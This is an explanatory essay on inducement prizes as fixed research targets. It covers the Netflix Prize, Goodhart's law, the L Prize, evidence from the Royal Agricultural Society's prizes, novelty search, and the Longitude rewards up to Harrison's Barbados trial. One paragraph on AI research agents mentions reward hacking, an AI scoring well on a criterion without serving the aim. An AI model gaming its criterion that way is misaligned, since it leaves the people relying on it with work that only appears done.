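# Inducement Prizes and Grand Challenges as Fixed Targets for Research

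## What a prize target is made of

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated target. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and governments, charities and companies have since offered others for spacecraft, vaccines and software. The sponsor states the result it will pay for and leaves the method to the entrants, so the prize's success depends heavily on how closely that result matches what the sponsor wants.

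In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The company wanted better recommendations and used rating accuracy as a "proxy question", in Xavier Amatriain's phrase, because it was easier to measure. Thousands of teams entered and one won in July 2009, but Netflix never put the winning entry into service. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside the company, gives two reasons. The extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort of running a blend of hundreds of models, and Netflix had by then shifted its attention from predicting ratings to other ways of personalising its service.

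Netflix did benefit from the contest. A year in, a team with an 8.43% improvement won a smaller progress prize, and Netflix adapted two of that team's 107 algorithms, both of which were still running in 2013. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported that the chief executive, Reed Hastings, thought the company had got much more than its money's worth. But by Amatriain's account, the useful work came early, and Netflix had no use for the further improvement from 8.43% to 10%, which took almost two more years.

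### Prizes, grants, patents and awards

Other ways of paying for research depend less on how a target is worded. A grant funder picks a researcher on the strength of a proposal and pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed period. Buyers provide the reward through higher prices, and no official has to decide beforehand which inventions are worth having. The economist Heidi Williams points out in *Innovation inducement prizes* that some people who would have paid what the product costs to make cannot afford the patent holder's price. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* classes awards for past work, such as the Nobel prizes, as recognition prizes, which honour an achievement the sponsor had not requested.

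Like a patent, an inducement prize rewards only success, but the sponsor defines success in advance. According to Challenge Works, which has designed and run more than 100 prizes, most modern prize programmes let entrants keep their intellectual property, so winners often get both kinds of reward.

Economists sort these funding arrangements into push and pull. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for effort, including salaries, equipment or a research proposal. Pull funding, as the Market Shaping Accelerator (2023) defines it, rewards "outputs and outcomes". Prizes are pull funding and so, as Williams points out, are patents. With pull funding, the sponsor doesn't have to guess who is most likely to succeed or what the work should cost, and the risk of failure moves to the entrants.

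Prizes also lack a safeguard that grants have. If a funded project drifts, the grant-maker and the researcher can agree on a new direction. A prize sponsor who changes the terms partway through penalises entrants who have already spent their own money working to the old ones, and Challenge Works warns that entrants may withdraw if the rules change too often. The sponsor therefore has to exercise most of its judgement in setting the target, before anyone starts work.

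### The parts of a target

The aim is what the sponsor of the research wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The target is the published package that stands in for the aim, and it has five parts:

- the criterion, which is the measurable condition or score that decides how an entry fares;
- the test, which is the procedure that produces the measurement;
- the judge, who applies the criterion and settles disputes;
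- the payment rule, which turns a result into a reward;
- the end date, after which the offer lapses or the contest closes.

Netflix's criterion was a 10% cut in root mean squared error. To compute it, take the gap between each predicted rating and the rating the member really gave, square the gaps, average them and take the square root:

RMSE = √( average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

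The Netflix Prize scored entries by the root mean squared error of their predicted ratings, an exact quantity that any competent judge could check, unlike "better recommendations". Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Cinematch, Netflix's own system, had an error of about 0.95 of a star, and the winner's was 0.8567.

A grand challenge is a publicly announced, ambitious research target open to many competitors, with or without a cash prize. In a benchmark challenge, the organisers score methods on a common task, often using data the entrants have not seen. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets a stated specification. The table breaks down two prizes, an AMC for a pneumococcal vaccine, and CASP, a benchmark challenge in predicting protein shapes.

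| Case | Aim | Criterion | Test | Judge | Payment rule | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards (1714) | Safer navigation | Longitude to within one degree, with more money for half a degree | Voyage from Britain to the West Indies | Commissioners of Longitude | Threshold, in three steps | None |
| Ansari XPRIZE | Cheaper, less risky commercial space travel | A private craft able to carry three people to 100 km, twice in two weeks | The flights themselves | XPRIZE Foundation's judges | Threshold | End of 2004 |
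| Pneumococcal AMC | Vaccination in poor countries | A vaccine that meets the specification and that countries request | Regulatory review, then orders | Independent committee | Per unit | End of 2020 |
| CASP | Knowing a protein's shape from its sequence | Closeness to the shape found by experiment | Proteins with unpublished structures | Independent assessors | Ranking, no cash | Each round has its own |

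### Payment rules and hidden tests

A threshold rule pays for reaching a fixed level, with nothing extra for exceeding it. A ranking rule pays for doing better than the other entrants, however well or badly they all do. Challenge Works calls these two rules first-past-the-post and best-in-class, and associates the first with speed and the second with quality and novelty. A per-unit rule pays in proportion to the amount delivered or used. In Williams's example of an advance market commitment (AMC), a poor country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of treatments. If no country wants the product, the developer earns nothing, even if the product passes every technical check.

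Sponsors can combine the rules. Netflix set a threshold, but once a team had crossed it, the others had a final "last call" period to do better. Two teams tied to four decimal places, and the one that had submitted about twenty minutes earlier won the million dollars.

Neither of those teams could have known for certain how it stood, because Netflix used a hidden test, one whose answers the organisers withhold from entrants until they have submitted. The company kept back two sets of ratings. It published each team's score on one of them, the quiz set, on a leaderboard. Only Netflix knew the scores on the other, which decided the prize, as Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains. The second set was needed because entrants can learn about the hidden ratings from a published score. A team that submits repeatedly and keeps whatever improves its score gradually fits its method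 to the ratings behind the leaderboard, and may get no better at predicting other ratings. The runner-up led narrowly on the quiz set, by 0.8553 to 0.8554, so a contest decided on the public scores would have had a different winner.

### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Tuning a model to the leaderboard is a mild case of gaming, which means scoring well on the criterion in a way that does not serve the aim. Gaming does not have to break any rules, and people may do it without realising.

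The general principle behind it comes from central banking. In the 1970s several central banks adopted monetary measures as targets because those measures had moved with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the lesson in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the criterion of a prize.)

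Several different things can go wrong under that one slogan. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and the simplest needs no bad faith at all. Suppose an entry's score M is its true worth G plus some random error:

M = G + error

A judge who picks the entry with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If G and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, an entry that scores two points above the mean on M is, on average, only one point above the mean on G. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and no sponsor with an imperfect measure can avoid it.

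In the extremal version, competition pushes scores into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal version, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher raises scores by altering the grades. The adversarial version involves a second party with goals of its own. Prize sponsors create this situation deliberately, since entrants want the money or prestige and the sponsor wants something else.

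The amount of harm depends on how wrong the measure can be at its worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score ever higher becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Unless these are vanishingly rare, a hard enough search for high scores will tend to find them. The proof assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is often untrue in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails. They could still construct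 a case of over-optimisation when the discrepancy was heavy-tailed. Prizes attract extraordinary entries, so a sponsor who has checked that a criterion works for ordinary ones has yet to test it on the harder cases.

### Three ways a target can fail

Goodhart's law describes only some of the ways a prize target can fail. A sponsor may leave part of the aim out of the target, entrants may meet the target in a way the sponsor never intended, or events may make the target obsolete.

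The US Department of Energy launched the L Prize in 2008 to find a replacement for the 60-watt light bulb. The department wanted a bulb that people would buy, but its tests covered only energy use, light distribution, colour and brightness, not price. Philips passed them and collected $10 million in 2011. The bulb reached shops the following April at $60, according to Svensson (2012), in *Rebates to cut price of $60 LED bulb*. The contest guidelines had named a price of $22 for the first year, after rebates from electricity companies, but they only "strongly encouraged" manufacturers to meet it, as Bangor Daily News' *Government subsidized green light bulb carries costly price tag* (2012) reported. A Philips spokesperson told the newspaper that the bulb cost more partly because the contest required it to run on 10 watts instead of 12.5.

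The department's National Energy Technology Laboratory, which helped to run the contest, however, credits the Philips entry with stimulating competition, after which prices fell and many rival bulbs appeared (NETL, 2024). That may be right, but it is hard to know how far prices would have fallen anyway.

The sponsors of an earlier prize had protected themselves against the same gap by tying most of the payment to sales. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification in 1993, but to collect most of the money it had to sell at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the price, and Whirlpool never received the prize. Williams counts this as a failure to spread the technology, but the sponsors did not pay for a refrigerator that few people wanted.

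A prize can go unclaimed if its criterion includes too many requirements. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that would be 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents, need no invasive sample and give immediate results to health workers with a primary education and at most two hours' training. Nobody claimed the money. The policy specialist Thomas Kalil, whom Williams cites, blames the number of requirements, although a larger purse might also have helped.

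An unintended route to the prize is harder to foresee than an omission. A sponsor can spot an omission by comparing the criterion with the aim, but people can exploit a criterion even when nothing is missing from it. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras in order to kill them. Manheim and Garrabrant use it to show how an incentive can break the link it relies on. Before the bounty, a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild, but afterwards it might have come from a farm. To catch this, a sponsor has to imagine what a stranger would do for the money, or appoint a judge with the power to ask where the snakes came from.

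A target that was sensible when the sponsor wrote it can also become outdated. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film at all. Streaming let the company see what people played, and ratings became much less important while the contest was still running. A more careful definition of error would not have prevented this. The progress prizes helped, because they gave Netflix working algorithms before its business had changed.

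AI research agents are AI systems that plan and carry out research steps towards a goal with little human direction. All this now applies to them too, because whoever uses one has to give it a criterion of success. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy. An agent that can try thousands of routes to a high score has many chances to find one that misses the aim. This kind of gaming by an AI system is called reward hacking.

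## Deciding whether to set a fixed target

A sponsor with a research aim can offer a prize, hire a laboratory, fund a promising proposal or leave the work to inventors who hope for a patent. The economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) and concluded that any of the three could be the best choice. In Wright's model, the best choice depends on how much the sponsor knows, compared with the researchers, about what an invention is worth and what it will cost to produce.

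### What the sponsor knows

If the winner has to give up the patent, a prize avoids the high prices that patents bring, but someone must decide in advance how much to pay. According to Challenge Works' summary, Wright favours prizes when the sponsor is well informed about both value and cost, and patents when it is not, because under a patent the inventors make that judgement.

The sponsor needs to know the cost because a purse can be too large as well as too small. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to the public, each attempt costs a team $2 million, and each team has an even chance of success, independently of the others. A second team raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, which is worth $2.5 million, more than the team's costs. A third team adds only $1.25 million, less than its costs, so two teams is the best number. But if the sponsor offers the full $10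 million, four teams will enter, because each can expect to win about $2.3 million. Together they spend $8 million, and the expected net gain to the public drops from $3.5 million to about $1.4 million. A purse of $6 million would attract exactly two teams.

Economists call this a common-pool problem. Each extra team gets most of its expected winnings by reducing the other teams' chances of winning, and it spends more than the added chance of success is worth.

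A sponsor who knew all the figures in this example could simply hire two teams. Wright prefers prizes and patents to contracts when the cost of research is uncertain, and prefers contracts when the work is incremental and likely to succeed. In the model, prizes work best on problems that have a moderate chance of being solved and that few people are able to work on.

These conditions conflict, because the sponsor needs a fair idea of the cost to set the purse, but the better it knows the cost, the less reason it has to offer a prize. A prize therefore makes sense when the sponsor can put a rough value on the result and a rough limit on the cost, but cannot tell which team or method will succeed. Challenge Works argues that modern prize designers can make these estimates by interviewing experts and future users before they set the terms.

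Shavell and van Ypersele's *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (2001) proposes letting the inventor choose between a patent and a cash reward, so that the government needs less information. If the government offers $5 million, an inventor who expects to earn $8 million from a patent will keep the patent. One who expects $3 million will take the cash, and anyone may then use the invention freely. Because inventors can always choose the patent, a badly judged reward cannot make the incentive to invent weaker than it is under patents alone, although the government may overpay.

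In Michael Kremer's patent buyout, which Challenge Works also reviews, rival firms bid for a finished invention's patent to establish its value. The government normally pays the inventor that value plus a markup and puts the invention in the public domain. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent instead, which gives the firms a reason to bid honestly.

The sponsor of an inducement prize has to describe an invention before it exists, unlike in Kremer's auction, where bidders value an existing one. Some of what makes an invention good is very hard to write down in advance.

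### Measured and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and objectively and workers would respond to a bonus. They argue that most jobs combine several tasks, and the measures cover only some of them. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more test preparation, but the teachers may take the time for it from encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not record. A bigger bonus makes this worse, because each hour of unmeasured work then costs the teacher more in lost pay. A weak incentive, or none, can therefore produce better work overall than a strong incentive for part of the job.

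A grant is a research sponsor's closest equivalent to a fixed wage. The argument for grants depends on researchers doing reasonable work without being paid by results, which is plausible for many scientists but not guaranteed.

*A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) applies the same idea to large prizes for breakthrough technology. Most of these prizes let the winner keep the patent, which makes little sense if the point of a prize is to avoid patents. Galasso and colleagues explain this by assuming that a sponsor can measure and write into the rules only some of the work behind an invention. The cash pays for that part, while the patent gives the inventor a reason to work on the rest, such as making the product pleasant to use or easy to repair, because customers will pay more for it.

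To illustrate this with a simple model, suppose an invention is worth m + u to society, where the sponsor can measure m but not u. Producing both parts costs the inventor (m² + u²)/2, so the cost per unit of adding slightly more is m for the measured part and u for the unmeasured part. Each part therefore becomes more expensive as the inventor does more of it. Because every unit is worth 1 to society, society would want the inventor to increase each part until adding more costs 1 per unit, which happens at m = u = 1.

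| Incentive | m | u | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Prize for reaching m = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patent that captures 40% of the value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Prize and patent together | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

With the prize alone, the inventor does exactly what the criterion requires. With the patent alone, the inventor earns 0.4 for each unit of either part, measured or unmeasured, and stops at 0.4 units of each. With both, the inventor does all of the measured part for the prize and some of the unmeasured part for the patent.

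A prize that lets the winner keep the patent also needs a smaller purse. A prize on its own must pay at least 0.5 to cover the inventor's costs. When the winner keeps the patent, sales bring in 0.56 against costs of 0.58, a loss of 0.02. The inventor could instead ignore the prize and make a profit of 0.16 from the patent, so a purse of 0.18, which covers the loss and matches that profit, is enough to make entering worthwhile.

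A prize alone does better than a patent alone when the patent captures less than about 29% of an invention's value. A treatment for a disease of very poor people might earn its inventor only 5% of what it is worth, and at that share the patent's net value is less than 0.1.

The model simplifies by assuming that effort always produces the intended result, that there is only one inventor and so no race, and that the sponsor knows the right level of m and measures m perfectly, which makes gaming impossible. It also leaves out the people who can't afford the patent holder's price, which makes the patent look better than it is.

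Its most important assumption may be that work on m does not make u any harder. But engineers have limited hours, like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Suppose that this competition for time adds mu/2 to the cost. Under a patent alone, the inventor chooses about 0.27 of each. If the sponsor adds a prize for m = 1, even the first small amount of u costs 0.5 per unit and earns only 0.4, so the inventor drops the unmeasured work altogether. The prize still raises net value from about 0.43 to 0.5, but it could do harm overall if u mattered more to society than to the customers.

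In the full model, Galasso and colleagues find that a prize with patent rights is often better than either a patent race or a prize that puts the technology in the public domain. They also find that patent races favour speed over quality, a bias that a prize can correct. When the solution is easy to describe, they prefer a cash prize alone, with the technology free for everyone, because a patent would encourage little work that the prize doesn't already measure.

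A sponsor that intends to use the invention has another way to reward value that it could not specify in advance. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies a buyer who wants a new idea and then wants someone to carry it out efficiently. In the best scheme, the buyer rewards the innovator mainly through the follow-on contract and uses cash only as a supplement. The buyer favours the innovator for that contract if the idea turns out to be worth more than a certain amount, and puts the innovator at a disadvantage if it is worth less.

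### Evidence from a century of farm machinery

The most thorough evidence on whether prizes encourage invention at all comes from English agriculture. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, founded in 1838, held a show in a different town almost every year. It usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could compete and what the prizes would be. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) matched the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 with British patents.

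The Society's engineers tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and measured how hard a horse had to pull each plough. From 1847 they kept the public out until the judges had finished, partly to prevent cheating. The judges could also withhold a prize, as they did in 1877, when the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind cut corn into sheaves and they decided that none of the entries worked well enough. They kept the competition open and gave the medal the next year to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

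Simply comparing prizes with patents would be misleading, because the Society may have offered prizes in fields where invention was already speeding up. But between 1856 and 1872 it followed a fixed three-year rotation, settled in 1855: machines for tillage and drainage, then for growing and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops and animal feed. The pace of invention in each field is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance, so Brunt and colleagues trust the evidence from these years most.

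They counted entries, patents, and patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that the invention was worth something. The table gives their estimates, with each column calculated separately.

| Outcome | Doubling the prize money | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants, 1839–1939 | 7% more | 53% more |
| Entrants, 1856–72 | 12% more | 144% more |
| Patents, 1839–1939 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
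| Patents, 1856–72 | Under 1% more | 12–16% more |
| Renewed patents, 1856–72 | No detectable effect | 23% more |

Prizes clearly attracted entrants. The evidence that they produced more inventions is weaker, because it comes only from the rotation years. The gold medal estimates are also less certain than their size suggests, because the Society announced just 16 gold medals in the years with surviving schedules, often alongside money. The estimates for entrants and renewed patents lose statistical significance in some calculations that also account for the money.

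The cash prizes were modest, averaging about a third of the price of one winning machine. Doubling the number of prizes without changing their average value brought in 23% more entrants, whereas raising the average value brought in slightly fewer. Brunt and colleagues conclude that manufacturers wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers. That seems right for firms that had a machine to sell and about 100,000 visitors at a typical show, but it is much less clear that a medal would persuade anyone to spend years developing a vaccine.

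Brunt and colleagues also tested whether prizes moved inventors from one kind of machine to another without increasing invention overall. They found no significant tendency for inventors to switch fields when the Society announced a prize. Patents also rose among people who never entered the competitions, which suggests that a wider group learned from the announcements where farmers needed improvements. In their working paper, they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase. In the journal version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), they concluded more cautiously that redirected effort explains part of it.

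Brunt and colleagues raise two further doubts. Inventors may have patented more simply because they were about to show their machines to competitors, and some may have held back an invention until its category was up for a prize.

The Society of Arts in London, an older society that later became the Royal Society of Arts, had less success. It gave out several thousand inducement prizes but at first refused to award them to patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of its records from 1750 to 1850, found that people with commercially valuable inventions typically patented them and ignored the prizes. The agricultural society accepted patented machines, so its entrants did not have to choose between a patent and a prize. The contrast fits Galasso and colleagues' view that cash and patents work better together, though the two societies differed in many other ways.

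### How little is known about modern prizes

Evidence of this quality barely exists for today's large prizes. Challenge Works reviewed the research and reports that robust evidence on their effectiveness is lacking and that the case for them relies heavily on historical examples. Challenge Works runs prizes for a living, so its favourable judgements need some discounting, but this admission goes against its interest and is probably reliable.

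The effects of prizes are hard to measure, partly because every prize is different. Researchers usually have no comparable case to show what would have happened without the prize. According to Challenge Works, the few studies that make a convincing comparison find positive effects, but on intermediate results such as the number of entrants.

Supporters often point instead to the money that entrants spend. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE spent a combined total of more than $100 million, and Challenge Works reports a similar ratio for a lunar lander prize. These figures show that a prize can attract effort, but they do not measure how much of that effort the teams would have made anyway or how much was duplicated. In the example with four teams and a $10 million purse, the extra spending made the prize wasteful.

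### When the objective gets in the way

Engineers already knew how to work towards a better reaper. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that a fixed objective can lead the search away from the solution when the aim is more ambitious. Their main evidence, in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), comes from simulated robots in a maze.

A small neural network steered each robot. An evolutionary algorithm tested many networks, copied the ones with the best scores, made random changes to the copies and repeated the process. In one version of the experiment, a robot scored well by finishing close to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it scored well by finishing far from where other robots had finished, regardless of the goal.

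The harder maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal. Robots selected for closeness to the goal went into these dead ends and stayed there, because the real route first led away from the goal and so lowered their score. In 40 runs of each method, selecting for closeness produced a successful robot three times, novelty search 39 times, and random selection four times. Selecting for closeness therefore did no better than random selection in this maze.

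Unlike random search, novelty search accumulates skills, because a robot soon runs out of new ways to crash into the nearest wall and can then reach new places only by learning to steer. Some of these skills later turn out to lead to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones, and their central claim is that these often look nothing like what they lead to. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations, Stanley bred an image of a car from another visitor's alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face. Similarly, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephony decades before anyone used them to build electronic computers.

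If this is right, a sponsor that pays for visible progress towards a distant goal may be paying people to pursue dead ends. But there are several replies, some of which draw on Lehman and Stanley's own work.

The maze was small and closed, so a robot that kept looking for new places would eventually find the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep being novel indefinitely by wandering into open space, and both methods nearly always failed. Research offers far more ways than a maze does to be novel without getting closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley also defined novelty by where a robot finished, which is closely related to the task. If they had rewarded new patterns of wheel movement, they would probably have produced many robots that moved in unusual ways but few that reached the goal.

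The algorithm applied its closeness score to every robot in every generation, whereas a prize with a threshold rule pays only at the end and leaves entrants free to take any route. The maze result is therefore a stronger warning against leaderboards and payments for partial progress than against prizes themselves. Even so, entrants have to raise money along the way, and investors may well want to see them getting closer to the target.

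Computer scientists have since combined the two approaches. Later algorithms divide the possibilities into many types and keep the best example of each, rather than looking for one best solution. A mediocre design of an unusual type can then survive long enough to lead to better ones. The agricultural society had done something roughly similar by letting its judges give awards to inventions that nobody had asked for, and it handed out 498 silver medals after announcing only 205. It also found that its plan could be too rigid. In 1868 its journal complained that an improvement might have to wait two years for its turn in the rotation, and the Society later abandoned the scheme.

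Lehman and Stanley themselves accept objectives for modest aims, where people can already see the intermediate steps. Their view agrees with Wright's advice against using prizes for long shots, although Wright's reasoning was quite different.

### A checklist for sponsors

A sponsor can work through these questions before writing any rules.

- Would you still want the result if everything the criterion leaves out were as bad as the rules allow? If not, either measure more of it or find another reason for entrants to care about it.
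- Who will reward the unmeasured part? Customers may do so if the winner keeps the patent, and a buyer can do so with a follow-on contract or a market test. If nobody will, a grant is probably safer.
- Do you already know who could do the work and roughly what it would cost? Then hire them.
- How much would the market pay without you? A prize adds most where a patent would earn the inventor only a small share of the invention's value.
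- How many teams do you want, and what purse would attract that many? Estimate their costs and chances before announcing a figure. Recognition may replace some of the money if winners have something to sell.
- Can experts describe plausible next steps, even if they disagree about which is best? If they cannot, pay for open-ended exploration first, or let the judges reward useful results that nobody requested.
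- Will you still want the result when it arrives? If you may not, as happened to Netflix, pay for useful results on the way.
- Can you afford to test the entries properly? The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and the expense was a major reason why it later cut back its competitions.

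## Writing the criterion: the Longitude rewards

When the British Parliament offered its longitude rewards in 1714, nobody could tell which method would work, so a prize was a reasonable choice. Parliament set an unusually clear criterion, a distance in miles that an astronomer could check. But the Act also required a method to be "practicable and useful", and nobody had decided how to test for that. John Harrison, the clockmaker who met the distance criterion, spent more than ten years arguing with his judges over the money.

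### Finding longitude at sea

A navigator could work out latitude, the distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the noon Sun. Longitude, the distance east or west, is harder to find because the Earth's rotation carries every place on the same latitude under the same Sun and stars each day. Sailors estimated it by dead reckoning, which meant starting from a known port, logging their speed and compass heading, and adding up the movements on a chart. Map Happenings (2022) describes how currents, stretched ropes and unreliable sandglasses all caused errors. These errors grew until the crew next recognised land.

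The rotation also provides a solution, because the Earth turns 360° in 24 hours, which is 15° an hour, or one degree every four minutes. If it is noon on board and 12.20 in Greenwich, the ship is 5° west of Greenwich. Local time is easy to find in clear weather, so the hard part is knowing the time in Greenwich.

A ship could carry that time on a clock, or a navigator could work it out from the positions of the Moon or Jupiter's satellites. According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, Isaac Newton told a parliamentary committee that a watch would work in principle. But nobody had yet made one that could keep time despite a ship's rolling, changes in temperature and damp, and differences in gravity between latitudes.

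Popular histories trace the Act to a disaster in 1707, when four warships struck the Isles of Scilly and as many as 2,000 men died. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, gives more weight to the campaign for a reward led by William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, who may have been the first to blame the disaster, wrongly, on poor knowledge of longitude. They were promoting their own scheme, in which ships anchored along the sea lanes would fire shells at regular intervals.

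### The 1714 Act, clause by clause

The preamble, transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*, lists Parliament's aims: safer and quicker voyages, the preservation of ships and lives, trade, and the honour of the kingdom. It adds that several methods were already "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". Baker sets out the main clauses that followed.

- Parliament appointed 24 Commissioners, by name or by office, to judge proposals.
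- If five or more of them thought a proposal promising, they could have the Navy release money for trials, up to £2,000 in total.
- After the trials, a majority would decide whether the method was "Practicable, and to what Degree of Exactness".
- A method accurate to one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles, would earn £10,000. The reward rose to £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30 miles.
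- Half of the reward fell due when the Commissioners agreed that the method kept ships safe within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest. The other half fell due after a successful voyage to the West Indies.
- A method that missed all three tiers but was "of considerable Use to the Publick" could still earn a smaller sum.

The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, by the National Archives' estimate in AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025).

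Parliament offered this money to the "First Author or Authors" of a "Method", as quoted in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors*. The word "method" mattered later because one good watch may or may not amount to a method. The Act also required the method to be "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but set a single voyage as the test. As Oxford University Press' *The historian and the longitude* (2017) explains, the Commissioners eventually had to ask whether one voyage could establish that a method was useful.

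### What the top tier demanded of a clock

Half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes of time. A voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, or 42 days, so a clock that drifted steadily in one direction could gain or lose only 120 ÷ 42, or just under three seconds a day. The same calculation gives the daily limit for each reward tier.

| Reward | Largest error | In time, at the equator | Steady drift over 42 days |
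|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 miles | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds a day |
| £15,000 | 40 miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds a day |
| £20,000 | 30 miles | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds a day |

Lines of longitude get closer together away from the equator, so the 30-mile limit allows a slightly larger timekeeping error, about 2 minutes 6 seconds at the latitude of Jamaica. Map Happenings puts the error of even a good watch of the period at up to 15 minutes a day, about 300 times what was allowed.

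A clock does not have to run at exactly the right speed, however. If it gains the same amount every day, the navigator can subtract the gain. Clockmakers called this daily gain or loss the rate of going, and the error that matters is what remains after allowing for it:

remaining error = (clock time − true time) − (rate × days elapsed)

A watch that gains ten seconds a day is seven minutes fast after six weeks. That would put the ship's calculated longitude off by 1¾° unless the navigator knew the rate and corrected for it.

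Correcting for a clock's daily rate creates a loophole. A single reading at the end of a voyage gives only the total error, and dividing that by the number of days always gives a rate that corrects the error to zero. If entrants could name the rate afterwards, any watch would pass, however erratic. The judges therefore need the rate in writing before the ship sails. Parliament defined its accuracy tiers only by distance, understandably, since nobody knew then whether the winning method would involve a clock.

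### Jamaica and Barbados

Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. Fellows of the Royal Society supported him when he came to London in the 1730s. His first sea clock, H1, was tested on a voyage to Lisbon, and in 1737 the Commissioners held their first recorded meeting to discuss it. They granted him £500 to build a better clock, five times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary. By 1760 their grants had reached £4,000, according to Oxford University Press's 2017 article. Harrison spent 19 years on his third clock but then relied instead on a large watch, H4, which he had finished in 1759.

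His son William sailed with the watch for Jamaica in November 1761. On the way he used it to predict when the ship would sight Madeira. Gould (1995), in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century*, relates that the captain offered five to one that the watch was wrong, but held his course and saw the island the next morning. Gould gives the error at Jamaica, after correction for the watch's rate, as five seconds, or little more than a mile. For the whole round trip, the 1810 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica gives an error of 1 minute 54 seconds, or about 28 miles, just inside the limit.

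The Commissioners, increasingly called the Board of Longitude from 1760, did not accept the result. In his 1767 *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, Harrison complained that they had appointed three people to do the calculations and refused to let him name someone to check them. They then told him that the watch had failed and withheld the figures for three years. When the figures reached the House of Commons, he wrote, two of the calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

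The Board had a better objection, but sources disagree about whether it was true. According to Map Happenings, the Board declared the trial inconclusive because Harrison had not specified the watch's rate before the voyage. Gould, who sympathised with Harrison, says that the correction used a "declared rate". If Harrison did not declare the rate beforehand, the five-second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks.

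Some critics also argued that the watch might have passed by luck. Suppose that a mediocre watch's error after six weeks follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of four minutes. Such a watch would come within the two-minute limit on 38% of voyages, so a single pass would be weak evidence that a watch was good. But it would come within five seconds only about once in 60 voyages. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the Jamaica figure, provided that nobody chose the rate afterwards.

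The Board gave Harrison £2,500 and insisted on a second trial, which corrected several faults in the first. The Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to establish the island's longitude from Jupiter's satellites, because a mistake in the reference longitude would look like a mistake in the watch. This time, MacTutor reports, Harrison stated the corrections for the watch before it left. He also asked for a written promise that he would get the reward "without further Trouble" if the watch passed. By Harrison's account, Lord Sandwich, presiding over the Board, replied that the instructions already implied this.

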